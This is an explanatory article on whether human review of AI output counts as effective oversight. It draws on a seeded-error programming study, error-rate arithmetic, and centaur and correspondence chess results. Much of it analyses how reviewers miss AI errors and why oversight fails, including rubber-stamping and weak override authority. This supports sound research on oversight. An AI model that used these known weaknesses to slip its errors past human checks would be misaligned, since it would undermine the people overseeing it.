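# Does human review of AI output count as oversight? Evidence from centaur chess and automation research

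## What human review of AI output is, and when it reduces errors

Human review of AI output means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. A radiologist confirms or rejects a spot that software has marked on a scan. A caseworker signs a benefit decision drafted by a program, and a programmer reads an AI agent's code before adding it to a product. Engineers and lawyers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, the output before it takes effect. Human review is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on where AI agents go wrong, cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Legislators also rely on human review, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act.

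The person's contribution is less clear. Some reviewers catch mistakes, but others approve whatever they are given, and a reviewer can also introduce errors by changing correct output.

### Working with a machine and checking its work

Some of the optimism about people and AI comes from chess. An engine is a chess program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. A centaur is a team of one or more people and one or more engines in which a person decides the move. Centaurs did well in the 2005 to 2008 tournaments in freestyle chess, where players may use any help, including engines, databases and other people. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared software engineering today to centaur chess. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that 15 to 20 years ago a human checking an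 AI's moves could beat a human or an AI alone, and that machines have since surpassed the human-AI pair.

A centaur chess player does more than check an engine's moves. The player chooses which lines to explore, can compare one engine's analysis with another's, and builds up a view of the position before deciding on a move. A reviewer of AI output usually receives one finished output to accept or reject, often without seeing the alternatives. To reject it for a good reason, the reviewer has to redo some of the work that a centaur player does along the way. The chess results are therefore evidence that a person can add something while working on a problem with a machine, but they don't show whether the same person would catch the machine's mistakes when reviewing a queue of finished outputs.

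*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, from least to most demanding. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that the person and AI together outperform either alone. Other researchers call this result complementarity, and strong centaurs achieved it. Review can be worthwhile without complementarity, for instance when a person who is worse than the machine overall still catches a particular kind of blunder.

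### How errors get past a reviewer

Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works, and so missing available evidence of its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. A reminder to check may help a complacent reviewer, but it does little for one who sees the contrary evidence and explains it away.

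The reviewer's task also depends on the kind of error the machine makes. A radiologist who relies on software may miss a tumour it left unmarked, or may agree when it marks healthy tissue as cancer. Rejecting a false mark means rechecking one place, while finding an unmarked tumour means searching the whole image, so skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

People can check AI output and still miss its errors, as an experiment with programmers shows. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python functions with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded error, which is a known error that researchers plant to see whether reviewers catch it. The flawed code passed the automatic checks, but the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants made some further check in 65 of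 the 71 tasks. They produced evidence that exposed the error in 35 tasks and recognised it in 30 of those. They repaired the error in 26 of those 30 tasks and in two others by different routes, for a total of 28 of the 71 (39%).

In six tasks nobody checked further, which looks like complacency. In five, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but accepted the code anyway, which could be automation bias or a misreading of a test result. In the largest group of failures, 28 tasks, participants did check, but they reran a supplied example, asked the agent to look again, or tested for a risk unrelated to the defect. Neither complacency nor automation bias describes these failures well. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a check that could have led to a different decision, so a reviewer can visibly work at checking and still be rubber-stamping. Reviewers can also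 feel that they have checked properly. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or blocks. Errors after review come from two places: wrong outputs that slip through, *e*(1 − *c*), and right outputs that the reviewer spoils, (1 − *e*)*f*. So

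final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be *e*. Review lowers it only if the reviewer removes more errors than he or she creates, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. For example, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs might catch half of all errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs.

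| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The reviewer is the same in every row, but removes about a third of the errors with the weaker system and more than doubles them with the best one. Review breaks even when *e*/(1 − *e*) equals *f*/*c*, which here means an error rate of about 3.8%. A reviewer who approves everything, with *c* and *f* both at zero, leaves the error rate unchanged, and in the bottom row this results in fewer errors than conscientious review.

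A catch rate alone therefore doesn't show whether review reduces errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewing systems over them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false positives. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. If 1% of output is wrong, a reviewer who catches 71% of the errors reduces the total only by wrongly overriding less than about 0.7% of the correct output.

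The example holds *c* and *f* fixed, but both rates vary with real reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act. A more suspicious reviewer acts on weaker evidence, which raises both rates, while a more trusting one lowers both. Raising the catch rate without also raising false overrides takes better information or more skill.

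*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in high-loss fields, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so a more accurate AI leaves errors that are harder to catch. If the catch rate in the example fell from 50% to 30% while false overrides stayed at 2%, the break-even error rate would rise from 3.8% to 6.25%. Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may matter as much as the rate itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers checked AI drafts. A reviewer told that the error rate was 3%, when it was 30%, looked things up less and let more errors through.

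Counting mistakes also treats them as equally bad, which they often aren't. Blocking an honest payment for a day does less harm than letting a fraudulent one through. In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer catches five errors and spoils about 20 correct outputs, so review is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least four times as much harm as a spoiled output, even before counting the reviewer's pay. *Counting the Bandages* weighs time against errors in a similar way, using an experiment in which consultants with GPT-4 finished a task 11.5 minutes sooner but were correct 24.5 percentage points less often. Dividing 11.5 minutes by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, so if a wrong answer takes longer than that to fix, using GPT-4 takes more time overall. By the same calculation, a reviewer who spends five minutes per output and reduces errors from 10% to 6.8% saves time only if an average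 error creates more than about 156 minutes of work.

The formula also assumes that catching an error produces a correct output. This is true for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting one answer supplies the other, but not for a diagnosis with twenty candidates or a page of code. In those cases, a reviewer may see that something is wrong without knowing what would be right. In four of the programming tasks, participants recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. When a reviewer can only block an output, the benefit depends on what replaces it.

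### What to compare the reviewer with

The share of outputs that reviewers approve does not show whether they are catching errors, though it is often the one number organisations have. Suppose a system is wrong 3% of the time and two reviewers each approve 97% of its outputs. One rejects exactly the wrong outputs, so no errors remain. The other rejects 3% at random. In every thousand outputs, this reviewer catches about one of the 30 errors and turns about 29 correct outputs into errors, leaving about 58. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so someone has to plant errors or independently establish which outputs are correct.

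Studies of AI assistance often test whether people do better with the AI than without it. That comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it is little evidence of whether the reviewer is a safeguard, because a person who copied every answer from a superior machine would also improve. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks otherwise associated with using the AI. That definition implies a different comparison, between the AI with a reviewer and the same AI without one.

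Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report numbers for both comparisons in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid online participants to judge whether factual statements were true, and showed them the AI's estimate in only some conditions.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere | 74.9% |

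The assisted group scored 3.4 points higher than unaided people but one point lower than the AI alone. In an earlier round of the experiment, assisted people scored 73.5%, so the fair reading is that on average they added nothing to the AI's performance, because two opposite effects offset each other. When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by following it, mostly because they overrated their own information. When the AI was unsure, they did better than it did. Where its estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. Leaving only the uncertain cases to people produced the best result.

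Agarwal and colleagues used the behaviour they had measured in 2024 to predict how people would perform with a stronger model. They predicted that having people decide every case would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1% with GPT-4o, but lower it from 86.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. These are predictions about amateurs on one task, and people might defer more to a model they knew was better. Still, the predicted effect changes from a gain to a loss, as the formula implies, and at an error rate far above 3.8%.

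### Conditions to look for

Whether a reviewer can clear the break-even point depends largely on independent information, competence, time, authority to refuse, and feedback. These conditions overlap with those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which requires that the overseer can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has self-control, and intends to reduce the risk.

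A reviewer first needs independent information, because nothing else makes up for its absence. A reviewer with no evidence about whether an output is right will reject right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so *c* equals *f* and review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. Independent information can come from a patient in the room, an original document, or a test the reviewer devised. Asking the same AI to check its own answer adds little.

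Competence is the ability to use that information. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Competence can also decline through deskilling, in which people lose their own ability at a task after a machine takes over the practice. A reviewer who was qualified on the first day may therefore no longer be qualified some years later.

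Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of that gap is the time a repair takes. Time promised for review is easily lost when the volume of work rises. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants now use AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

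Reviewers need to be able to reject AI output in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to let a person make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes employment offices in Poland where advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The EDPS also reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, could override the system in theory but worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many passed notices without proper review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, where managers measure throughput, overriding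 the AI should not harm reviewers' careers.

Reviewers learn from feedback which of their decisions were wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Practice may explain part of the increase, and participants' confidence barely changed. In many jobs, reviewers find out late or never whether they were right, and planting errors in the work is one of the few ways to give them feedback. However, this trains them on the mistakes someone thought to plant. In Litvak's test, all seven planted errors that every system missed were passages deleted from a paper, and it is unknown how well the planted errors match those in real papers.

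## The freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008

Chess players get the feedback that most reviewers lack, because every game ends in a result. By the late 1990s, they also had machines as strong as the best of them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player used a PC running chess software of his choice. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. With only ten games across the two matches, the difference in results could also have been chance.

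### Eight tournaments where anything was allowed

The PAL/CSS tournaments opened this kind of chess to everyone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored them and the German magazine Computerschach & Spiele (CSS) organised them on Playchess, an internet chess server. Entrants could play individually or in teams, or let an engine play by itself, so the results mix centaurs with unassisted engines.

| Event | Winner | Who was behind the name |
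|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005) | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen |
| 2 (2006) | Zor_Champ | A team using the Hydra supercomputer |
| 3 (2006) | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, and team |
| 4 (2006) | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
| 5 (2007) | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen |
| 6 (2007) | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich |
| 7 (2007) | Ibermax | Anson Williams |
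| 8 (2008) | Ultima | Eros Riccio |

The first event had 48 players in its qualifier, and several later ones drew more than 100. Each player usually had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, an average of 75 seconds a move in a 60-move game. Some events allowed 90 minutes plus 30 seconds. The second event's final allowed only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds, according to the game record *Zor Champ (Computer)* on Chessgames.com. Four of its eight finalists were engines playing alone. The organisers then lengthened the time limit to give the human players more time to analyse.

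### How two amateurs won in 2005

The favourites in 2005 were two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer that the sponsor was developing. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that neither was among the eight entrants who advanced from the main event to the knockout matches. The field of 43 included grandmasters, other titled players, the top computer teams and eleven qualifiers. The 16-processor Hydra played without human involvement and scored 3.5 points out of 8. The 32-processor Hydra had a person intervening and scored 4, but its team had installed a new version two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

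An unknown entrant called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, a point ahead of the field each time. The other three semi-finalists were grandmasters. ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600.

ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398 (Stephen's own report gives 1381). Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. The pair used three ordinary PCs and engines anyone could buy, mainly Shredder and Fritz. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov had been helping them, which he denied.

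Kasparov's often-quoted conclusion ranked "weak human + machine + better process" above a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, above a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

The 2005 results are weak evidence for either half of this claim. Only one of the Hydras was a computer alone, and it played eight games in the main event. Kasparov had no description of how the grandmasters worked with their engines, so the main evidence that their process was inferior is that they lost, in a final decided by a single game. ZackS's later results are perhaps a better guide. ZackS finished 54th of 112 in the sixth event's qualifier in June 2007. A month later the team was 33rd of 118 on the freestyle rating list after 65 games, behind many specialists but ahead of the grandmasters Tony Kosten and Petr Hába. So the amateurs' success was not a fluke, but they did not keep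 their lead.

### What the winners did during a game

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each important decision they began with a shortlist, usually of three moves or fewer, drawn from their own experience of similar positions or from moves that the engines agreed on. They divided the lines between them for analysis. When either found something strong, they looked at it together and compared Shredder's and Fritz's evaluations.

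They also relied on knowing how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and on looking further ahead than the engines did. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead, so it can misjudge a position if something decisive happens just past that limit. A person can get round this by playing a promising line forward on the board and having the engine search again from there.

Much of the work came before the game. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games with engines on the Playchess server. Dobrov had found a good answer to their first-choice opening, so before the third game of the final, Stephen and Cramton switched to a backup that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. They picked a move order that Stephen did not normally play, because they guessed that Dobrov would reply quickly with the line they had studied most.

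He did, and at move 16 they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used some of his time. At move 18 they double-checked the queen move they had prepared and found a better square, from which the queen kept a black rook out of play. At move 23 almost every engine ranked a quiet advance of the h-pawn first. They moved the queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to put his own queen on a worse square before he could push his central pawns. They then used their extra time to find out which plans worked. Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better at move 27, but Dobrov resigned at move 58.

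The method failed when time ran short. In an earlier match they learned who their opponent was only minutes beforehand and had no time to prepare. In one game they could not resolve a complicated position and chose a move that left them "probably even lost". In the next, after some arguing, they missed the best continuation and with it a chance to win.

Other strong players arranged the work differently. In ChessBase's *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit* (2006), a finalist in the fourth event describes running two copies of the same engine. One copy searched for the single best line on a borrowed four-processor machine, and the other listed the best two to four moves so he could see at once whether any alternatives were worth checking. He had previously run a different engine for a second opinion, but dropped it.

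Only some of these activities resemble review. The closest is the decision at move 23, when the players rejected the engines' recommendation for a reason they could state. Winning the game does not show that they were right, since nobody knows how it would have gone after the engines' choice, and they advanced the h-pawn one move later anyway. Comparing two engines is like getting a second opinion, and it helps to the extent that the engines make different mistakes. Knowing an engine's habits would also help a reviewer decide what to check most carefully.

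Drawing up a shortlist and preparing an opening are part of producing the answer rather than checking it. Most reviewers also can't save time on easy cases to spend on hard ones if they have to keep pace with a queue. The players recorded some of the moves where they overruled the engines, but they didn't count how often they overruled them or how often they were right. The tournament score reflects the net effect of the errors they caught, the good moves they spoiled, and everything else they did.

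### Did centaurs beat engines?

The sixth event gives the clearest comparison because its reporter noted how entrants were playing. Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the event, reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) that about half of the 112 players in the qualifier let their engines play automatically. One of these, Mission Control, took first place. It was a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, while other high-end entrants had four or eight. Five centaurs and five engine-only entrants reached the final. Engine-only entrants made up about half of both the field and the finalists, so having a person involved made no visible difference to the chance of qualifying.

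The final went better for the centaurs, as Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

| Player | Listed in the qualifier as | Qualifier (of 8) | Final (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajlich | Centaur | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Flyingfatman | Engine | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Cato the Younger | Centaur | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Klosterfrau | Centaur | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rentner2 | Centaur | 6.0 | 4.5 |
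| Mission Control | Engine | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| PvP | Engine | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| New Man | Engine | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Kreuzfahrtschiff | Centaur | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Ultra-d | Engine | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The five finalists listed as centaurs and the five listed as engines had the same combined score in the qualifier, 29 points. In the final, the centaurs scored 25 points and the engines 20. Two of the labels are not quite right. Flyingfatman, listed as an engine, had switched to centaur play late in the qualifier, and Nickel counts him among the centaurs who dominated the final. Klosterfrau, listed as a centaur, played only two games of the final that way and left the rest to his engine and a strong opening book. Both scored 5.5 in the final, so swapping them doesn't change the totals. But an average lead of one point per player over nine games, with only ten players, is weak evidence that centaurs were stronger.

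One game does show what a person could add. Flyingfatman led Mission Control into a sharp, fashionable opening and then played a fairly new move missing from the engine's opening book. The engine kept moving quickly when the position required a long search. Three moves later Flyingfatman moved a bishop to prepare an attack about ten moves deep. The attack worked because of a sacrifice that was too many moves ahead for the engine to find in time, and Mission Control resigned two moves after the bishop move. When Rentner2 tried the same opening in round seven, Mission Control played a different 17th move and drew, presumably because its operator had fixed the problem.

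In that game, a person exploited the weaknesses of someone else's engine, which is closer to the work of an attacker or tester than to that of a reviewer correcting their own machine's output. Tournament results do not separate the two skills, because a centaur could do well by setting traps for opposing engines while improving few of their own engine's moves.

Preparation also makes the comparison harder to interpret. When Nickel played against Mission Control in the qualifier, he couldn't tell whether it was an engine or a centaur. Before the final, everyone knew which it was, and its opponents had three weeks to prepare. Mission Control's drop from first to sixth may therefore have had as much to do with losing surprise as with the value of human judgement during the games.

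Even an engine-only entry involves human work. Mission Control's operator had entered the previous event under another name and finished second last in its final. He blamed that result on bugs, disconnections and a bad move in the opening book, and credited his improvement to better book preparation, fewer bugs and some luck. Hardware also varied, but the machine with the most processors finished in the middle of the final, so computing power alone did not decide the result.

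Players also chose whether to play as centaurs. Someone with 32 processors may see little reason to intervene, while someone who knows an engine well has good reason to, and Rajlich had written the engine that many of his rivals were using. The organisers never isolated the human contribution, which would have required giving entrants the same engine, computer and opening book and choosing at random who could intervene.

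The other events are no more decisive. Nickel reports that an engine player tied for first with Rajlich's team in the third event's main tournament. Centaurs could compete with engines in these years, before engines became so strong that people could add little, but the standings cannot show whether centaurs were stronger, or by how much.

### Grading the moves with a later engine

The computer scientist Ken Regan avoided some of these problems by grading the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with about as many by engines playing alone. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships between 2005 and 2008, and half from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines. Each performance had to include at least 100 moves.

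Regan then ran Stockfish 4, a stronger engine released in 2013, on every position. He measured how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move and how much worse the player's moves were, on average, by Stockfish's evaluation. He calculated this average error both in raw form and scaled to allow for positions where one side was already ahead.

In a ranking by agreement with Stockfish, freestyle players took eight of the top ten places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle players would have taken about half the places. Measured by average error, however, they did "not quite break even".

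Agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of how serious a player's mistakes are, because it counts an equally good move as a miss and treats a slight inaccuracy like a blunder. It may also favor centaurs, because a team that picks moves on which several engines agree will probably agree more often with another engine, without necessarily playing better. Of the two measures, average error is more useful to someone setting up a review process, and by that measure freestyle players had no advantage.

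The error comparison may have been unfair to the freestyle players. Regan traces their result to the CEGT games, which had much lower average error than the other computer events. The CEGT games he used allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, or three minutes a move, more than twice what players had in the faster freestyle events. The extra time may account for some of the difference.

Regan also cautions that his engine analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds per move, less than the players had, though he argues that it can still distinguish better play from worse over many moves. He notes that an earlier version of the study used Rybka 3 as the judge, which could have favoured the many teams that had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish reduced that risk because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed during the tournaments.

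Another difficulty is that the 850 freestyle performances include some by engines playing alone. They cover all the PAL/CSS tournaments, including the sixth event's qualifier, where about half the players let their engines play automatically. The study therefore compares engines with a mix of centaurs and engines, which would hide part of any advantage the centaurs had.

### Did good chess players make good centaurs?

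If centaurs were strong because of human judgement, better chess players should have made better centaurs. The tournament results were mixed on this point. Grandmasters took three of the four semi-final places in 2005. None qualified for the final of the sixth event, but three international masters (the title below grandmaster) did.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament. Players had no help in ordinary games, could consult an engine at any time in centaur games, and chose and tuned an engine that then played by itself in engine games. The data included the PAL/CSS events and later tournaments up to 2017. The researchers estimated how a player's ordinary chess rating affected the odds of winning or losing rather than drawing, controlling for the opponent's rating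 and other factors. Their coefficients imply the following effects for a player rated 100 points higher.

| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning rather than drawing | × 1.62 | × 1.01 |
| Odds of losing rather than drawing | × 0.67 | × 0.91 |
| Games analysed | 4,929 | 905 |

In centaur chess, a higher rating no longer helped people win. It seems to have helped them slightly to avoid losing (p = 0.04), although Krakowski and colleagues call the effect negligible. The strength of a player's engine made no detectable difference. A player's earlier record in centaur games did predict success, and a record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points.

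Krakowski and colleagues interpret this record as evidence of a new skill at working with machines. The record could also partly reflect lasting differences in equipment, since a player with a fast computer and a good opening book can use them again in the next tournament. The study's main controls do not include the computer's processing power.

They also tested directly whether ordinary chess skill went with skill at the new formats. They found no relationship for centaur chess and a negative one for engine chess, but the negative result deserves little weight because the p-value was 0.06 and the sample was only 84 games. The test also compares each player's results with their own results at other times, so it measures whether people become better centaurs as their ratings rise, not whether strong players make better centaurs than weak ones. The estimates in the table are more useful for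 the second question.

Self-selection could also explain the pattern if the best players avoided centaur games. There was little sign of this in 2005, when the average rating was 2,462 in centaur games and 2,487 in ordinary ones. The averages diverged in later years, but the findings held when the researchers looked only at 2005 to 2008.

Expertise in the subject should still help reviewers when it brings in information the machine lacks. A doctor may know something about a patient that the software does not, whereas a chess position has no hidden facts. The players in the study had an average rating slightly above 1,800 and their engines one of about 3,155, so a somewhat better player was adding more of a skill the engine already had in abundance. Everyone in the sample also belonged to the international chess federation, so the study had no complete beginners and can't show that reviewers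 need no expertise.

In the programming experiment described earlier, skill at programming seemed to help and experience with AI agents did not, which points the other way from the chess results. So neither a professional title nor long practice with a system is a safe substitute for testing both kinds of candidates on the same seeded errors.

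## Correspondence chess now that engines far outplay people

Correspondence players have days for each move, whereas freestyle players usually had little more than a minute. They exchange moves over the internet, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, lets them use engines. A championship final normally has 17 players, who all play each other at the same time and have 50 days for every ten moves.

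The finalists also have the skill and the motive to use that time. Jon Edwards won the 32nd final, which ended in 2022. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes running two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He worked for more than a decade to qualify, and he advises anyone with the same ambition to retire first. If people can still improve on the play of a much stronger machine, they should be able to do so in these finals.

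### The end of the centaurs' lead

The economist Tyler Cowen had discussed freestyle chess in his book *Average Is Over* as a case where a person and a computer together beat the computer alone. He was less sure by November 2013, when he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* that the best centaurs had been stronger than engines at 90 minutes a game in about 2008, but that 2013 or 2014 "may be another story". Some commentators already thought that people added nothing at that speed, though they still helped at a day per move. At a minute a game, people had been no help for some time. If this is right, people need more time to find something an engine has missed as engines improve.

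Three months later, a tournament began at almost exactly the speed Cowen had in mind. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that the 30 invited players could use any programs and hardware they liked. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Anson Williams, who had won the seventh PAL/CSS event in 2007, led on tie-break. So an experienced centaur player could still at least keep up.

In 2017, an engine called Zor reportedly won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. But in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum member called Ozymandias checked the official database and found that it didn't label some players as centaurs in rounds they had played as centaurs. One tournament with faulty labels is too little evidence to tell whether centaurs had become weaker than engines, but they no longer had an obvious lead.

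### Finals in which almost nobody wins

Correspondence chess used to be less even. Hans Berliner won the fifth final in 1968 with 14 points out of 16, three more than anyone else (Silver, 2022, *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*). A player who draws every game scores 8. The later scores come from the federation's records, including ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

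| Final | Years | Winner's score (of 16) | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–68 | 14 | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–11 | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 9 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 8.5 | 1 |

Even the small margins in the last two rows have little to do with chess skill. In the 32nd final, 119 of the 136 games were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that he seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, since they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. Edwards won another of the 17 when his opponent blundered, apparently by entering the wrong move. The Spectator's columnist counted only one of the remaining three as an ordinary win.

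Four players tied for first place with 9 points. Each had beaten the player who forfeited and one other opponent. The tie-break gives more credit for beating opponents who scored well. Edwards took the title because the opponent who made the slip against him finished half a point above the players the other three had beaten.

The 33rd final ended in August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports 126 draws and ten wins, all ten due to the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins share the title, which left out the six whose games with Dronov were drawn.

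The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter. By 23 August 2026, about 57 of its 105 games (54%) had finished, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Players can agree to a draw early, while a win usually takes longer, so the remaining games may be somewhat more likely to produce a winner. But the last 38 games to finish in the 32nd final were all draws, which gives little reason to expect many wins.

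### What Edwards could still find

Edwards does not think he won by having the fastest computers. His best example is a game from 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. At move 12, Edwards moved a bishop to a square that engines had long rejected because Black could reply by trapping a white knight. Even after days of analysis, engines rated the move as losing a piece. But once Black has trapped the knight, White can sacrifice a bishop next to the black king and win by force. When Edwards ran the engine from the position after the sacrifice, it confirmed that White was winning. He had written a book about this kind of sacrifice, which helps explain why he looked for it. Lobanov saw the danger two moves later and avoided the line, but lost anyway.

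In this game, Edwards proposed the move and the engine checked it. A reviewer who only approved or rejected the engine's suggestions would never have considered the bishop move. Edwards still needed the engine's check, because if the sacrifice had failed, he would have lost a bishop for nothing.

The win does not clearly show human superiority, because Edwards attributes it partly to Russian players' trouble getting powerful computers. The engines involved are also out of date. Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that neural-network engines have since changed everything. He ran his favourite old games through them and found serious errors in almost all.

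He now thinks that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. Such a position can keep its basic shape for dozens of moves, so a plan can run well past the point where an engine stops searching. Edwards tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to force one of Black's pawns to advance step by step until Black's position fell apart. The engines didn't help him choose between moves, because on move after move they gave more than a dozen options the same evaluation, even though he let them run for five days or more each time.

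At move 71, Black made the pawn advance that Edwards wanted. Edwards believed he could force the pawn's next advance too, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another approach and drew at move 119. According to The Spectator, he spent thousands of hours trying to win the game.

Equal evaluations can mean that the engine has failed to identify the better move, which is how Edwards interprets them. They can also mean that all the moves lead to a draw, in which case a person cannot improve on the engine's choice. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was different, because each statement was either true or false and so always had a right answer for a person to find. People did better than the AI on statements where the AI's confidence was low.

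When playing Black, Edwards often left the work to the engine. He describes three games from the final in which his opponents chose lines where the engine easily found a draw, and he let it do so. Much of his skill therefore lay in choosing when to rely on the engine and in steering towards positions where it was less reliable.

### What draws hide

All these draws don't prove that people have become useless in correspondence chess, though that may be true. A player can make many slightly inferior moves without losing, so small differences in strength don't show up in the score. Both sides in every game are also people with engines, so if human judgement improved everyone's play by the same amount, the games would still be draws.

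Better human judgement could still have a small effect on results that nobody has noticed. If each game had a one-in-fifty chance of being won through better human judgement, a run of 126 draws, as in the 33rd final, would still happen about 8% of the time.

The draws are better evidence about harm. If players often replaced sound moves with losing ones, their opponents would use engines to exploit the mistakes, and more games would be decisive. Serious false overrides must therefore be rare. Players may judge well when to overrule the engine, or they may hardly ever do it. As in freestyle chess, we can't tell from the results which is true, or whether players do slight harm that doesn't lose games.

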